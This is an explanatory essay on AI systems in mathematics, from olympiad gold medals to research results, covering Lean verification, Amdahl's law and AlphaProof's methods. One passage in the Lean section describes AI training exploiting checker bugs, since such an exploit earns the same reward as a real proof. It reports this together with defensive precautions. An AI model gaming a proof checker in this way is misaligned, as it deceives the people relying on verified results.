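# From olympiad gold medals to research mathematics: evidence on how far thinking alone can speed up progress

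## Olympiads, research mathematics and machine-checked proof

AI for mathematics tries to find, write and check mathematical arguments by machine. The field is nearly as old as the computer. In the 1950s Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in symbolic logic and which many people count as the first AI program. Its successors soon got stuck because, as *AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026) explains, the number of possible logical paths grows exponentially as proofs get more complex, and no computer can try them all. Machine learning helped because a trained system can guess which steps are worth trying. By the summer of 2025 such systems could solve school contest problems at gold-medal level.

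These results also bear on how much AI can speed up a field by thinking alone. Mathematics offers better evidence on this than almost any other field because it is close to thought-bound, meaning that thinking, human or machine, sets the pace of the work. A mathematician mostly has to think, whereas a biologist with a good idea still has to wait for cells to grow.

### What a proof is

The sum of two odd numbers is always even. Testing examples can't prove this, because there are infinitely many pairs, but a short proof can. Any two odd numbers can be written as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, where a and b are whole numbers, so their sum is 2(a + b + 1), which is twice a whole number.

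Longer proofs work the same way. Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, quotes the mathematician Mel Nathanson, who describes a proof as a series of lines that each follow simply from earlier lines or from theorems already proved. The chain starts from axioms, the statements that mathematicians accept without proof. Most mathematicians use nine axioms about sets, usually with a tenth, the axiom of choice. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no such list, if it is consistent, can yield every truth about the whole numbers. Working mathematicians know this, but most continue to work from these axioms.

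Almost nobody writes out a proof down to the axioms. Authors skip the steps a specialist could fill in, so a published proof is an argument addressed to a small group of experts, and its acceptance depends on them.

### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. Seven countries took part in the first, in Romania in 1959, and more than 110 now send teams of up to six. Under the IMO's *General Regulations*, contestants sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a limit of four and a half hours, an average of an hour and a half per problem. They may bring pens, rulers and compasses but no calculating devices. The IMO asks for complete proofs, not just answers. Each problem is worth 0 to 7 points, with some credit for partial progress, so a perfect score is 42. Team leaders and the host's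 coordinators assess every script separately before agreeing on the mark.

Somebody has solved every olympiad problem before a contestant sees it, because the national teams that propose the problems must submit solutions with them. Proposals must be new and stay within pre-university mathematics. A committee draws up a shortlist, and the team leaders, sitting as a jury, choose six problems from it.

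The six problems vary widely in difficulty. The organisers plan each day to run from easier to harder, so the two hardest are problems 3 and 6. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) shows that all six British students got full marks on problem 1, but only one got more than a single point on either problem 3 or problem 6. Another student still won gold, with four complete solutions and one point from problems 3 and 6 combined.

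About half the contestants receive a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. The jury decides the winners after the marking, so the score needed for each medal depends on how difficult the papers were. The figures below come from the IMO's *Results* for the years up to 2025 and from the British page for 2026.

| Year | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24 | 19 | 12 |
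| 2024 | 29 | 22 | 16 |
| 2025 | 35 | 28 | 19 |
| 2026 | 29 | 23 | 16 |

A score of 28 would have comfortably won gold in 2021 but earned silver in 2024 and 2025. "Gold-medal level" is therefore a rank among several hundred teenagers in a particular year. In 2025, 72 of 630 contestants won gold, and five complete solutions out of six were enough.

### How a research result gets made and checked

Research begins with an open problem, a question whose answer nobody knows. Mathematicians, often in small groups, may spend months or years on it. They then write a paper and usually post it online before sending it to a journal. The journal's editor asks one or more specialists in the area to referee it. Alex Kontorovich, a Rutgers mathematician who has edited a journal, says in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that a journal separately evaluates whether the mathematics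 is correct and whether it is interesting. Refereeing can take many months, and some journals have a backlog of more than a year between accepting a paper and printing it.

It is also fallible. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) includes significant mistakes by highly regarded mathematicians and a few from the author's own published papers. Granville distinguishes accepted proofs with gaps that their authors could repair, because the plan was sound, from those that turned out to be fundamentally wrong. Any result that relies on a wrong theorem may also be wrong, which is one of the worries behind *Conduct and Correctness in Mathematical Publishing* (2012).

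No researcher can recheck everything that a new result depends on, so people rely on authors they know and journals they trust, which the Simons Foundation calls a "trust bottleneck". Even the best mathematicians can be unsure of their own work. In 2021 the Fields medalist Peter Scholze publicly asked for help in checking a complicated new proof of his by computer.

### Language models, rewards and agents

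A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. When asked for a proof, it writes the proof one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from everything before it. This procedure doesn't guarantee a correct proof, because the model can produce steps that read well but are false, and a single false step invalidates the proof.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is one remedy. The model attempts a problem many times, an automatic check finds which attempts succeeded, and training makes similar attempts more likely. No person has to grade the attempts, so the process can run over millions of problems. The results depend on the quality of the check. If a problem has a numerical answer, the check can compare the model's final answer with the known one, though this also rewards correct answers reached by bad reasoning. For a proof,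 the check has to cover every step because there is no final number to compare.

AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal level in 2024, used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to check each step of its proofs. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that one model translated around a million problems from ordinary mathematical text into Lean, and a second model searched for a proof or disproof of each. Every proof that passed went back into training, which prepared the second model for harder problems.

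Developers can also use more computation while a model is working on a question, which is called test-time compute. This lets the model write pages of intermediate reasoning before it answers, or try many approaches and keep the best one. By early 2026, test-time compute had become widespread, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-initiated expert assessment. The gains were particularly large on complex reasoning tasks in mathematics, software engineering and science.

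An agent is a language model that works through many steps on its own, using tools. A mathematical agent's tools might be a program that tests small cases, a literature search, or a proof checker whose error messages the agent can act on. Several agents can divide a problem and exchange messages about it.

### What Lean checks, and what it leaves to people

In Lean, a computer checks every step of a proof, down to the basic rules of logic. Leo de Moura introduced the language in 2013 while he was at Microsoft. Other systems, some much older, do the same, but Lean is the most popular among mathematicians, in good part because of its shared library, Mathlib. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code. A proof that needs a standard inequality can cite it from Mathlib. According to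 *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), the library covers most of undergraduate mathematics, a substantial part of graduate mathematics and selected research topics.

A very small piece of Lean looks like this:

```
example : 2 + 2 ≠ 5 := by decide
```

The statement is between the colon and `:=`. The proof comes after `:=` and here is an instruction to check the statement by calculation. Lean accepts the line but rejects it if the 5 is changed to a 4.

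The next example has a statement but no proof. It is a variant of one in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, the blog of Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London.

```
import Mathlib
def FermatClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 2 < n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

The first line loads the library. The rest gives a name to the proposition that, for all natural numbers x, y, z and n, if n is greater than 2, then xⁿ + yⁿ does not equal zⁿ. Lean compiles this without an error, but the proposition is false, because Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Fermat's Last Theorem, which it resembles, also requires x, y and z to be positive.

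Lean would never accept a proof of that false version, so this mistake would be found quickly. A formal statement that is weaker than its author intended is a worse mistake, because it may be true and provable, and Lean will then certify the wrong theorem. Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but not that the statement is the intended one, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, so a person still has to read the statement.

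That reading is harder for some theorems than for others. For the Riemann hypothesis, Mathlib already contained a statement that specialists had vetted, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools matched the new proof to it. The reading is much harder for the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, because Mathlib lacks some of the necessary definitions. A formal statement of the conjecture proposed in November 2026, without any proof, relied on more than 10,000 further lines of code. Buzzard looked at 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code in October 2026 and found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

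The checker can also have faults, and Lean has had at least one bug that might have let a false proof through. This matters more when the proofs come from AI, because training rewards whatever passes the check, and exploiting a bug in the checker earns the same reward as a real proof. The manual therefore puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to deceive. It recommends keeping the trusted statement in a separate file and running the proof through several independently written checkers. Human error in the statement is one of the few risks that remain after these precautions.

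Lean does not help with the referee's second question, whether a result is interesting. As Kontorovich points out, it will certify that 17 + 18 = 35, which is correct but of no interest.

For most of Lean's history, the main obstacle to formalizing proofs was the labour. Thomas Hales wanted a formal version of his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, to put the result beyond doubt. That version, written in systems older than Lean, took about 20 work-years. Autoformalization, in which an AI translates ordinary mathematical text into formal code, became practical only in 2026. Mitchell Taylor says he was probably the worst student in the Lean course he attended in late 2025. In February 2026 a colleague suggested that they try language models on their own work, and within a month two of their joint papers were in Lean.

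Publishing habits have started to change in response. In *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, a September 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow observed that researchers now use a Lean proof as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written it up in a form people can follow.

### The interval

AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. About ten months later, they produced the first research results that mathematicians valued for their own sake. The reason for this delay helps show how fast thinking alone can advance a field.

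## The argument from mathematics to acceleration by thinking alone

Ten months is a short delay to anyone who expected AI to need decades to reach research mathematics, but long to anyone who thought research required only gold-level problem-solving. Deciding between these views requires an exact definition of thought-bound work and an argument specific enough that it could turn out to be wrong.

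### What counts as thought-bound

Work is thought-bound if thinking takes up nearly all the calendar time from the start until other people can rely on the result. Thinking, by a person or a machine, includes reading, trying out ideas, and writing and checking proofs, but not the time a manuscript spends unread in a referee's inbox. A quick test is to ask how long a project would still take if everyone on it could think instantly.

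Pure mathematics comes closest to passing this test. It does have experiments, but *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) quotes the mathematician Vladimir Arnold's remark that mathematics is "the part of physics where experiments are cheap". In the 1790s the teenage Carl Friedrich Gauss studied tables of prime numbers and guessed the rule for how primes become rarer as numbers grow. The proof came only in 1896 because other mathematicians first had to develop complex analysis, the calculus of complex numbers, which required more thinking but nothing physical.

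Theoretical computer science uses proofs to establish what computers can and can't do efficiently. Its researchers seldom have to run anything, so its progress depends on thinking about as much as progress in pure mathematics does. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) name both as fields where AI has made rapid progress, and they credit Lean and similar languages with making checking much easier.

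Numerical experiments are harder to classify. If a calculation takes a month on a supercomputer, even a brilliant mathematician has to wait a month for the result. The calculation doesn't count as thinking, even though AI models run on similar hardware, because it serves as an experiment, while a model's reasoning serves the same purpose as a person's thought. The distinction is less clear when someone thinks of a better algorithm that cuts the calculation from a month to a day.

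Software development is only partly limited by thinking. Writing and debugging code is thinking, but running a long test or waiting to see how users react to a new version isn't. Work on a script that only its author uses may be limited almost entirely by thinking, which is probably not true of a change to a bank's payment system.

Thinking takes up much of the time in laboratory biology, as it does in mathematics. For *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) asked eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led. The projects took 72 months on average, and 73% of that time went on tasks the survey classed as cognitive. This percentage overstates the time spent thinking, because those tasks include the whole publication process. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a study in which peer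 review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on a review in each round.

### The argument and its reversal

The argument from mathematics has four premises.

1. Thinking is almost the only thing that limits mathematics.
2. AI matches the best young humans on hard, self-contained problems.
3. If thinking is the only limit, research output should rise soon after AI reaches that level.
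4. What holds in mathematics holds for other thought-bound work, including parts of AI research.

If all four premises are true, the gold-level results of 2025 were an early sign of much faster progress in many fields. The last premise matters most. Some people expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software so quickly that several years of progress happen in one. Others expect something to block this feedback loop, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives two possible obstacles: new algorithms may get harder to find, and software progress may depend on computing hardware that nobody can expand as fast. Mathematics can inform this dispute only if the first three premises are true.

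A sceptic can accept the third premise, that output should rise soon after thinking stops being scarce, and use it to argue against the conclusion. If output doesn't rise soon after that point, then a shortage of the kind of thinking that olympiads test wasn't limiting progress in mathematics.

The reasoning is valid, but a long interval would not show which premise was false. Progress in mathematics might depend on more than thinking, or olympiad skill might be a poor measure of the thinking that research needs. A short interval could mean that thinking is the only limit, but it could also mean that developers met another obstacle and removed it within months.

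### Amdahl's law

How much faster thinking helps depends on how much of the work is something else. The computer designer Gene Amdahl described the relationship in 1967, for computations that several processors can share only in part. Let p be the share of calendar time that goes on thinking, and let s be the factor by which thinking speeds up. If a project used to take one unit of time, the thinking now takes p/s and everything else still takes 1 − p. The whole project therefore speeds up by this factor:

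speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a project takes 100 weeks, 80 of them spent thinking, making the thinking 100 times faster cuts those 80 weeks to 0.8 and leaves the other 20 unchanged. The project then takes 20.8 weeks, which is about 4.8 times faster. Instant thinking would save only the remaining 0.8 weeks and bring the speedup to 5.

| Share of time spent thinking | Speedup if thinking is 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
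|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

How much faster thinking could accelerate mathematics depends heavily on whether thinking takes up 80% or 99% of the time. If thinking became 100 times faster, a 99% share would allow about ten times as much acceleration as an 80% share.

Hebenstreit and colleagues do a similar calculation for a three-year biomedical project with 24 months of thinking and 12 of laboratory work. Thinking 100 times faster shortens the project to 12.2 months, roughly a threefold speedup. If robots also make the laboratory work 25 times faster, except for three months of biological processes that can't be sped up, the project takes 3.6 months, and the share spent on those processes rises from a twelfth to more than four-fifths.

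The formula is easy to misuse. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies it to chip design, assuming that engineers spend 20% of a project generating design code. Making that step 20 times faster speeds up the project by a factor of only 1.235. But the paper also warns that real projects don't run as a single sequence, and that AI agents may also speed up specification, debugging and verification, which would change p.

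Amdahl's law gives the time one project takes, but acceleration of a whole field means more results per year. A year's backlog at a journal delays every paper without reducing the number published annually. A fixed supply of referees does limit that number once authors write more than the referees can read. A field can also produce more by working on more problems at once, even if no single project finishes sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites this idea, known as Gustafson's law, as the counterpoint to Amdahl's.

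Some parts of mathematics seem well suited to many AI agents working in parallel. The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a list of about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős, and a thousand agents could work on those separately. They would help less with a proof in which each idea depends on the one before. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats this as a general limit on research, in which progress depends on the supply of researchers or the means of dividing and combining their work, whichever is scarcer. If AI makes researchers plentiful, coordination may become the limit.

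### Returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, applies the economic idea of marginal returns to intelligence. He argues that being smarter helps a lot with some tasks but little where something else is in short supply, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots.

The essay lists five things that could limit progress once intelligence is abundant: the speed of the outside world, data, the predictability of complex systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Amodei therefore rejects both the view that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little. He also argues that, over time, greater intelligence would make it possible to get around many of these limits.

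Amodei guesses that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He thinks a century of progress in a single year is much less likely, because many experiments depend on earlier ones and teach "things that can't be deduced logically". He acknowledges in the essay that these are guesses, and he heads a company that sells the technology.

This reason for a slower pace mostly doesn't apply to mathematics, however, because mathematics consists of things that can be deduced logically, with little dependence on the outside world. Data are rarely a problem either, since mathematical data, as He points out, contain no noise or experimental error. But a true statement may have no proof, or only one that is extremely hard to find, and the human constraints remain. Still, if the returns to intelligence are high anywhere, they should be high in mathematics.

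### What else limits mathematics

The first premise is right about physical experiments, but it leaves out large differences between kinds of thinking. For one thing, machine thinking costs money. In September 2026 AI systems solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. Tomašev and colleagues note that this took a large number of agents using the most advanced models. They call it a capital-intensive achievement and conclude that even in theoretical fields somebody has to decide how much each open problem is worth. This evidence suggests that mathematics is still limited by thinking, but that its pace now depends partly on the supply of chips.

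Somebody also has to check the results. Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, written two months after the gold-level results, imagined an AI system that produces 100 research papers a day, 99 of them correct. Kontorovich would not rely on it, because a mathematician would have to read all 100 to find the incorrect one and might still miss it. Raising the accuracy to 99.999% wouldn't solve this, because readers still couldn't tell which theorems were safe to build on. Kontorovich would prefer a system that wrote ten papers a year, each with a formally verified proof.

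A milder version of that scenario happened on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to He, mathematicians have been trying to digest them since. The papers range from work worthy of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, to claims that are wrong.

People also choose the questions. He observes that serious mathematicians prompted nearly all the major AI results of summer 2026, and that they knew what to ask and could recognise an answer. Choosing a question is also thinking, so the need for people to do it doesn't count against the first premise. But it does weaken the step to the third premise, because AI that speeds up only the search for proofs leaves the rest of the thinking at human speed.

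*The Novelty Bottleneck* presents a version of Amdahl's law in which AI agents handle the routine parts of a task and people handle whatever is new. If people had to do a tenth of the thinking in a mathematical project at their usual pace, the project could go at most ten times faster, even with no experiments or waiting. The paper's simulations illustrate the model's assumptions but don't test them. Still, under this model a sceptic can accept that thinking is the only limit on progress in mathematics and expect only a modest speedup. The limit depends on the share of the thinking left to people, which needs to be measured and can shrink as AI takes over more of the checking and choosing.

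### Do more problem-solvers produce more mathematics?

The third premise has a human parallel, since people who excel at olympiads often go on to do research. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed all 4,710 people who competed in the IMO between 1981 and 2000. Among contestants from the same country and year, each additional point out of 42 was associated with 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations later in life. Points on the hardest problems were the most predictive of later research output. A gold medallist was fifty times more likely to win a Fields Medal than someone with a doctorate from a top-ten mathematics department, although only about ten of the contestants won one.

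Olympiad skill is reasonable evidence of research ability in people, but weaker evidence of it in machines. A teenager who wins gold usually has other qualities that help in research, such as curiosity and years of persistence, and the score may partly reflect those. An AI system could have the olympiad skill without these other qualities.

The United States suddenly gained many excellent mathematicians after the Soviet Union collapsed. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) used earlier publication records to predict how many papers American mathematicians would have written without the émigrés. They predicted 9,482 papers a year for 1992 to 1999. The actual total, including 371 a year by the émigrés, was 9,245 a year, a difference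 small enough to be chance.

The Soviet newcomers displaced some American mathematicians. Americans whose research overlapped most with Soviet mathematics published 4,015 papers a year, compared with a predicted 5,062. Some moved to lower-ranked universities and others stopped publishing. Borjas and Doran attribute this to competition for journal space, readers' attention and research jobs, the number of which hardly changed. On their account, more talent could not remove these limits on mathematics in the 1990s.

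That is good evidence for the sceptic, but it has weaknesses. A second calculation, covering 1992 to 2008, found 284 more papers a year than predicted. This is about two-thirds of what the émigrés published in that period, though the margin of error includes no gain at all. Citations were also slightly above the prediction, which is weak evidence that the papers became a little more interesting. If journals have room for only so many papers, a count of papers doesn't measure how much mathematics people could have done.

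AI systems also differ from émigrés in that they don't need professorships, so the shortage of jobs, which caused much of the harm in the 1990s, wouldn't stop them from producing results. The shortage of attention still applies, and a system that can write hundreds of papers at once makes it far worse.

### What each side should expect

The third premise is that output should rise "soon", which has to be quantified. By human standards, a much longer interval would not have seemed strange. Agarwal and Gaule found that 90% of olympiad contestants who later earned a doctorate in mathematics did so within 13 years of their last contest.

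AI systems should be judged on a shorter timescale than human mathematicians. Amodei assumed that powerful AI would absorb information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed. At that rate, a problem that takes a mathematician two years would take an AI system about one to ten weeks. If gold-level skill had been enough, and developers had applied it to research immediately, important results should have appeared by autumn 2025.

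| Observation | If thinking is the only limit | If problem-solving is not the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Time from olympiad gold to valued research | Weeks or a few months | Years |
| Success rate on open problems | Rises along with contest scores | Stays near zero while contest scores climb |
| What ends the wait | More of the same ability, or simply using it | Removing some other obstacle |
| Results that mathematicians accept and use | Grow about as fast as the number of proofs | Fall far behind the number of proofs |

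The ten-month interval falls between the two predictions in the first row. It is too long for the strict claim that gold-level problem-solving was already enough and that developers used it fully, but too short for the claim that such ability has little to do with research. Missing ideas, tasks that were too long, a lack of feedback, or delays in release and use could each explain why the interval was longer than the strict claim predicts.

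The second row is the hardest to check because companies announce the open problems their systems solve but seldom say how many the systems tried. A list of solved problems can therefore grow quickly even if the success rate stays very low.

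## AlphaProof's silver-level result of 2024

The success rate at a contest is easy to calculate because the number of problems is known. In July 2024, two Google DeepMind AI systems together solved four of that year's six IMO problems. AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in Lean, solved problems 1, 2 and 6, and AlphaGeometry 2, which handles only geometry, solved problem 4. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, who chaired the problem selection committee, gave all four solutions full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold.

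No AI system had reached a medal score before. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) published AlphaProof's methods sixteen months later in the *Nature* paper *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*.

### The conditions

Experts translated each problem by hand into a formal language before the systems worked on it, and Google DeepMind (2025) adds that experts also had to translate the proofs back. The result therefore does not show whether AlphaProof could have understood a problem in ordinary English.

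The systems had to find the answers as well as prove them. Problem 1 was to find all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. The answer is the even integers, and the Lean version left a blank for it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model, helped AlphaProof fill the blank by writing and running small Python programs and suggesting hundreds of candidate answers, according to a passage from the *Nature* paper quoted in the forum thread that Wieser (2025) started, *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*. Many wrong candidates are easy to eliminate. For example, "all integers" fails at α = 1 and n = 2, because 1 + 2 = 3 is odd. AlphaProof then had to prove the right candidate.

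AlphaGeometry 2 solved its problem in 19 seconds once it had the formal version. AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while contestants have an hour and a half on average. When Eric Wieser (2024) announced the result to Lean users on the team's behalf in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, Kevin Buzzard asked whether three days on one problem could really count as silver, and joked that the students would also have solved far more with that much time. His point about speed was fair, but the idea that more time would have helped the students is less convincing for problem 6, which only five of the 609 contestants solved.

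AlphaProof left problems 3 and 5 unsolved. Both were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. Gemini had guessed the right answer to problem 5, but AlphaProof did not prove it. Someone in the forum thought a computer should do well at combinatorics because it can simulate games and try strategies. Wieser replied that a simulation can suggest a winning strategy but can prove that the strategy wins only by covering every possible reply from the opponent.

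### How AlphaProof looks for a proof

A proof in Lean usually consists of tactics, which are instructions such as "simplify this expression" or "split this into two cases". After each tactic, Lean displays the goals, the statements that still need a proof. The proof is finished when no goals are left.

AlphaProof treats this as a game for one player. The goals are the position on the board, a tactic is a move, and an empty list of goals is a win. Its search comes from AlphaZero, an earlier Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. It works like this:

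1. A language model reads the current goal and proposes six tactics. It also estimates how promising the position is.
2. Lean runs each tactic. If Lean returns an error, that move is dead. If not, the move leads to a new position with new goals.
3. The search picks a position to explore next. It favours positions with good estimates but also gives some time to those it has hardly visited.
4. If a tactic splits one goal into several, the search has to prove all of them before that branch counts as a success.

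The language model can produce nonsense at any point without harming the result, because a bad tactic wastes only the time Lean takes to reject it. The model needs to produce good tactics often enough for the search to find them. It is also small, with 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), according to the supplement to the paper by Hubert and colleagues. Some language models of the time had hundreds of billions.

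### Learning from 80 million statements

The model first learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of code and mathematical text, and then from 300,000 examples of tactics that people had used in Mathlib. This taught it roughly how to write Lean, but Mathlib contains too few human proofs to teach it much more. AlphaProof had to learn the rest from its own attempts, which required a very large supply of problems in Lean.

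Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that a version of Gemini translated the million or so source problems into 80 million Lean statements, a process called autoformalization. Many translations were presumably wrong, but this mattered less because a mistranslated problem is still a mathematical statement, and Lean can check a proof or disproof of it. AlphaProof spent half of its attempts trying to disprove the statements it was given.

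The training program also put increasing effort into statements the system couldn't yet prove. In the settings listed in the supplement, a statement that the system had fully proved got a thousandth of the weight of one classed as "interesting", and a disproved one got none. The first attempt at a statement was allowed 250 steps of search. Each failure raised the allowance by 17%, up to a limit of 16,000 steps, which was reached after 27 failures.

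By this stage, human examples from Mathlib made up only a tenth of the training material, and the rest came from AlphaProof's own work. This is the result's best evidence of how much a checker can help. A small model that began by imitating Mathlib went on to solve the hardest problem at an olympiad, mostly by practising against a program that accepts or rejects proofs.

The proofs look as though they came from such a process. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician who works with Lean, found that the solution to problem 2 opens with a proof by induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2. Induction is a way of proving something for all whole numbers, so using it on a single number is pointless. AlphaProof then did the entire proof inside the first case of the induction and treated the second case as trivial. Lean accepts valid steps even when they are pointless. Kim Morrison, another participant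 in the same discussion thread, thought AlphaProof had learned less from reading human proofs than from playing against Lean.

### Practising on variants of one problem

For the hardest problems, search alone wasn't enough, so AlphaProof trained further during the contest, using a method called test-time reinforcement learning. The system generates a huge number of variants of the unsolved problem (millions, according to the *Nature* paper) and tries to prove them. A variant might add an assumption, replace a general number with a particular one, or keep only half of the conclusion. Some variants are easy enough to solve, and training on their proofs makes the model better at the techniques this kind of problem needs. The process continues until the original problem is solved or time runs out.

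The supplement by Hubert and colleagues gives success rates on past IMO problems at four levels of computation, measured in time on a single TPU, Google's chip for AI. Fifty days of TPU time could therefore be half a day on a hundred chips.

| Subject | Search, 2 minutes | Search, 12 hours | Practice on variants, 50 days | Practice on variants, 500 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 44.8% | 53.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
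| Number theory | 38.6% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 75.7% |
| Combinatorics | 11.2% | 13.5% | 17.6% | 20.3% |

Scores were clearly higher with practice on variants, but practice also used a hundred times as much computation as the longer search, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from practice itself. For a rough comparison, extending the search from 2 minutes to 12 hours, a 360-fold increase, added about 8 percentage points in algebra. Switching to practice, with a further hundredfold increase in computation, added about 15. In number theory, the longer search added more than the switch did, 23 points compared with 9.

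Practice on variants helped most clearly with linear algebra problems from the Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates. Longer search raised the solve rate only from 16.5% to 16.7%, and practice then raised it to 27.8% and finally to 38.9%. On Putnam geometry problems, however, the rate fell from 39.5% to 30% after the switch from search to practice. On balance, practice seems to solve some problems that more searching would not, though few users outside a large company could have paid for it in 2024.

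AlphaProof's results on past IMO problems suggest that its two combinatorics failures in 2024 were not bad luck. Even with 500 days of chip time per problem, it solved only a fifth of the past combinatorics problems.

### What the systems found

One of AlphaProof's shortest published proofs is for problem 2 of the 2020 IMO. Four positive numbers, a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d, add up to 1, and the task is to prove that

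(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ < 1

The difficulty is in the powers, since numbers raised to themselves don't respond well to ordinary algebra. The proof has two steps. In the first, AlphaProof took from Mathlib a standard inequality between two kinds of weighted average, the geometric and the arithmetic. The inequality holds for any four positive numbers and any positive weights that add up to 1. AlphaProof used a, b, c and d in both roles, as the numbers and as the weights, which gives

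aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d²

With the awkward powers gone, it is enough to prove that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)(a² + b² + c² + d²) is less than 1. This new expression is only slightly larger than the original. For example, when a, b, c and d are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the original is about 0.56 and the new one is 0.60.

In the second step, AlphaProof passes the new inequality to a Lean tactic that multiplies known facts together and looks for a combination that proves the goal. There are far too many products to try them all, so the tactic works best with hints. AlphaProof's hints included the cubes of a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a. A good student might well think of the first step, but the list of cubes is harder to guess. A search can find it by trying many lists and using Lean to reject the ones that fail.

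AlphaGeometry 2, like AlphaProof, combines guessing with checking, but in a different way. In its predecessor, AlphaGeometry, a language model proposes extra points to add to the diagram, and a separate program applies the rules of geometry to work out everything that follows (Chen and Jiang, 2026, *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*). AlphaGeometry 2 trained on about ten times as many artificial problems, and its rule-following program was about a hundred times faster. It could solve 83% of the IMO geometry problems of the previous 25 years, up from 53% for AlphaGeometry.

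Problem 4 of 2024 concerns a triangle ABC, the centre I of the circle that touches all three sides from inside, and L, the midpoint of side AB, among other points. AlphaGeometry 2 added a point E on the line BI so that angle AEB is a right angle. Because the midpoint of a right-angled triangle's longest side is equally far from all three corners, L is as far from E as it is from A and B, which connects L to the line BI through E. Google DeepMind notes that E creates many pairs of similar triangles, and the proof follows from those.

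Both discoveries use existing tools in clever ways. Neither needed a new definition or theory, because olympiad problems are chosen to be solvable without one.

### AlphaProof Nexus

In July 2024, Lean users argued about how much AlphaProof's result meant for research. Asked whether AlphaProof could already be tried on research mathematics, Buzzard said no, because every IMO problem can be solved with a small, well-defined list of techniques. He mentioned proving the Riemann hypothesis as a test that everyone knew to be ridiculous. Less than 28 months later, an Anthropic mathematician and the company's AI had a proof. Gowers, whom Buzzard quoted in the same thread, was more hopeful and expected a useful research tool fairly soon. The mathematician Will Sawin proposed a test of intermediate difficulty, Bloom's list of Erdős problems, which then had 573 open problems. The list was long enough,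 and the average problem easy enough, that people regularly solved new ones.

Google DeepMind ran a test of this kind in 2026 with AlphaProof Nexus, AlphaProof's successor. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nexus solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the OEIS, an online catalogue of integer sequences. Those are success rates of 2.5% and 9% across all the problems attempted. Two of the Erdős problems dated from 1970. One of them asks whether an infinite set of whole numbers can be fairly dense even though no member divides the sum of two larger members, and Nexus constructed such a set.

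The OEIS results are probably less impressive than the Erdős ones. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark built from the same conjectures, warns that most of them have likely had little attention. For 47% of them, the catalogue entry for the sequence lists no links or references. Each Erdős problem that Nexus solved cost a few hundred dollars, but that figure leaves out the money spent on the other 344 problems.

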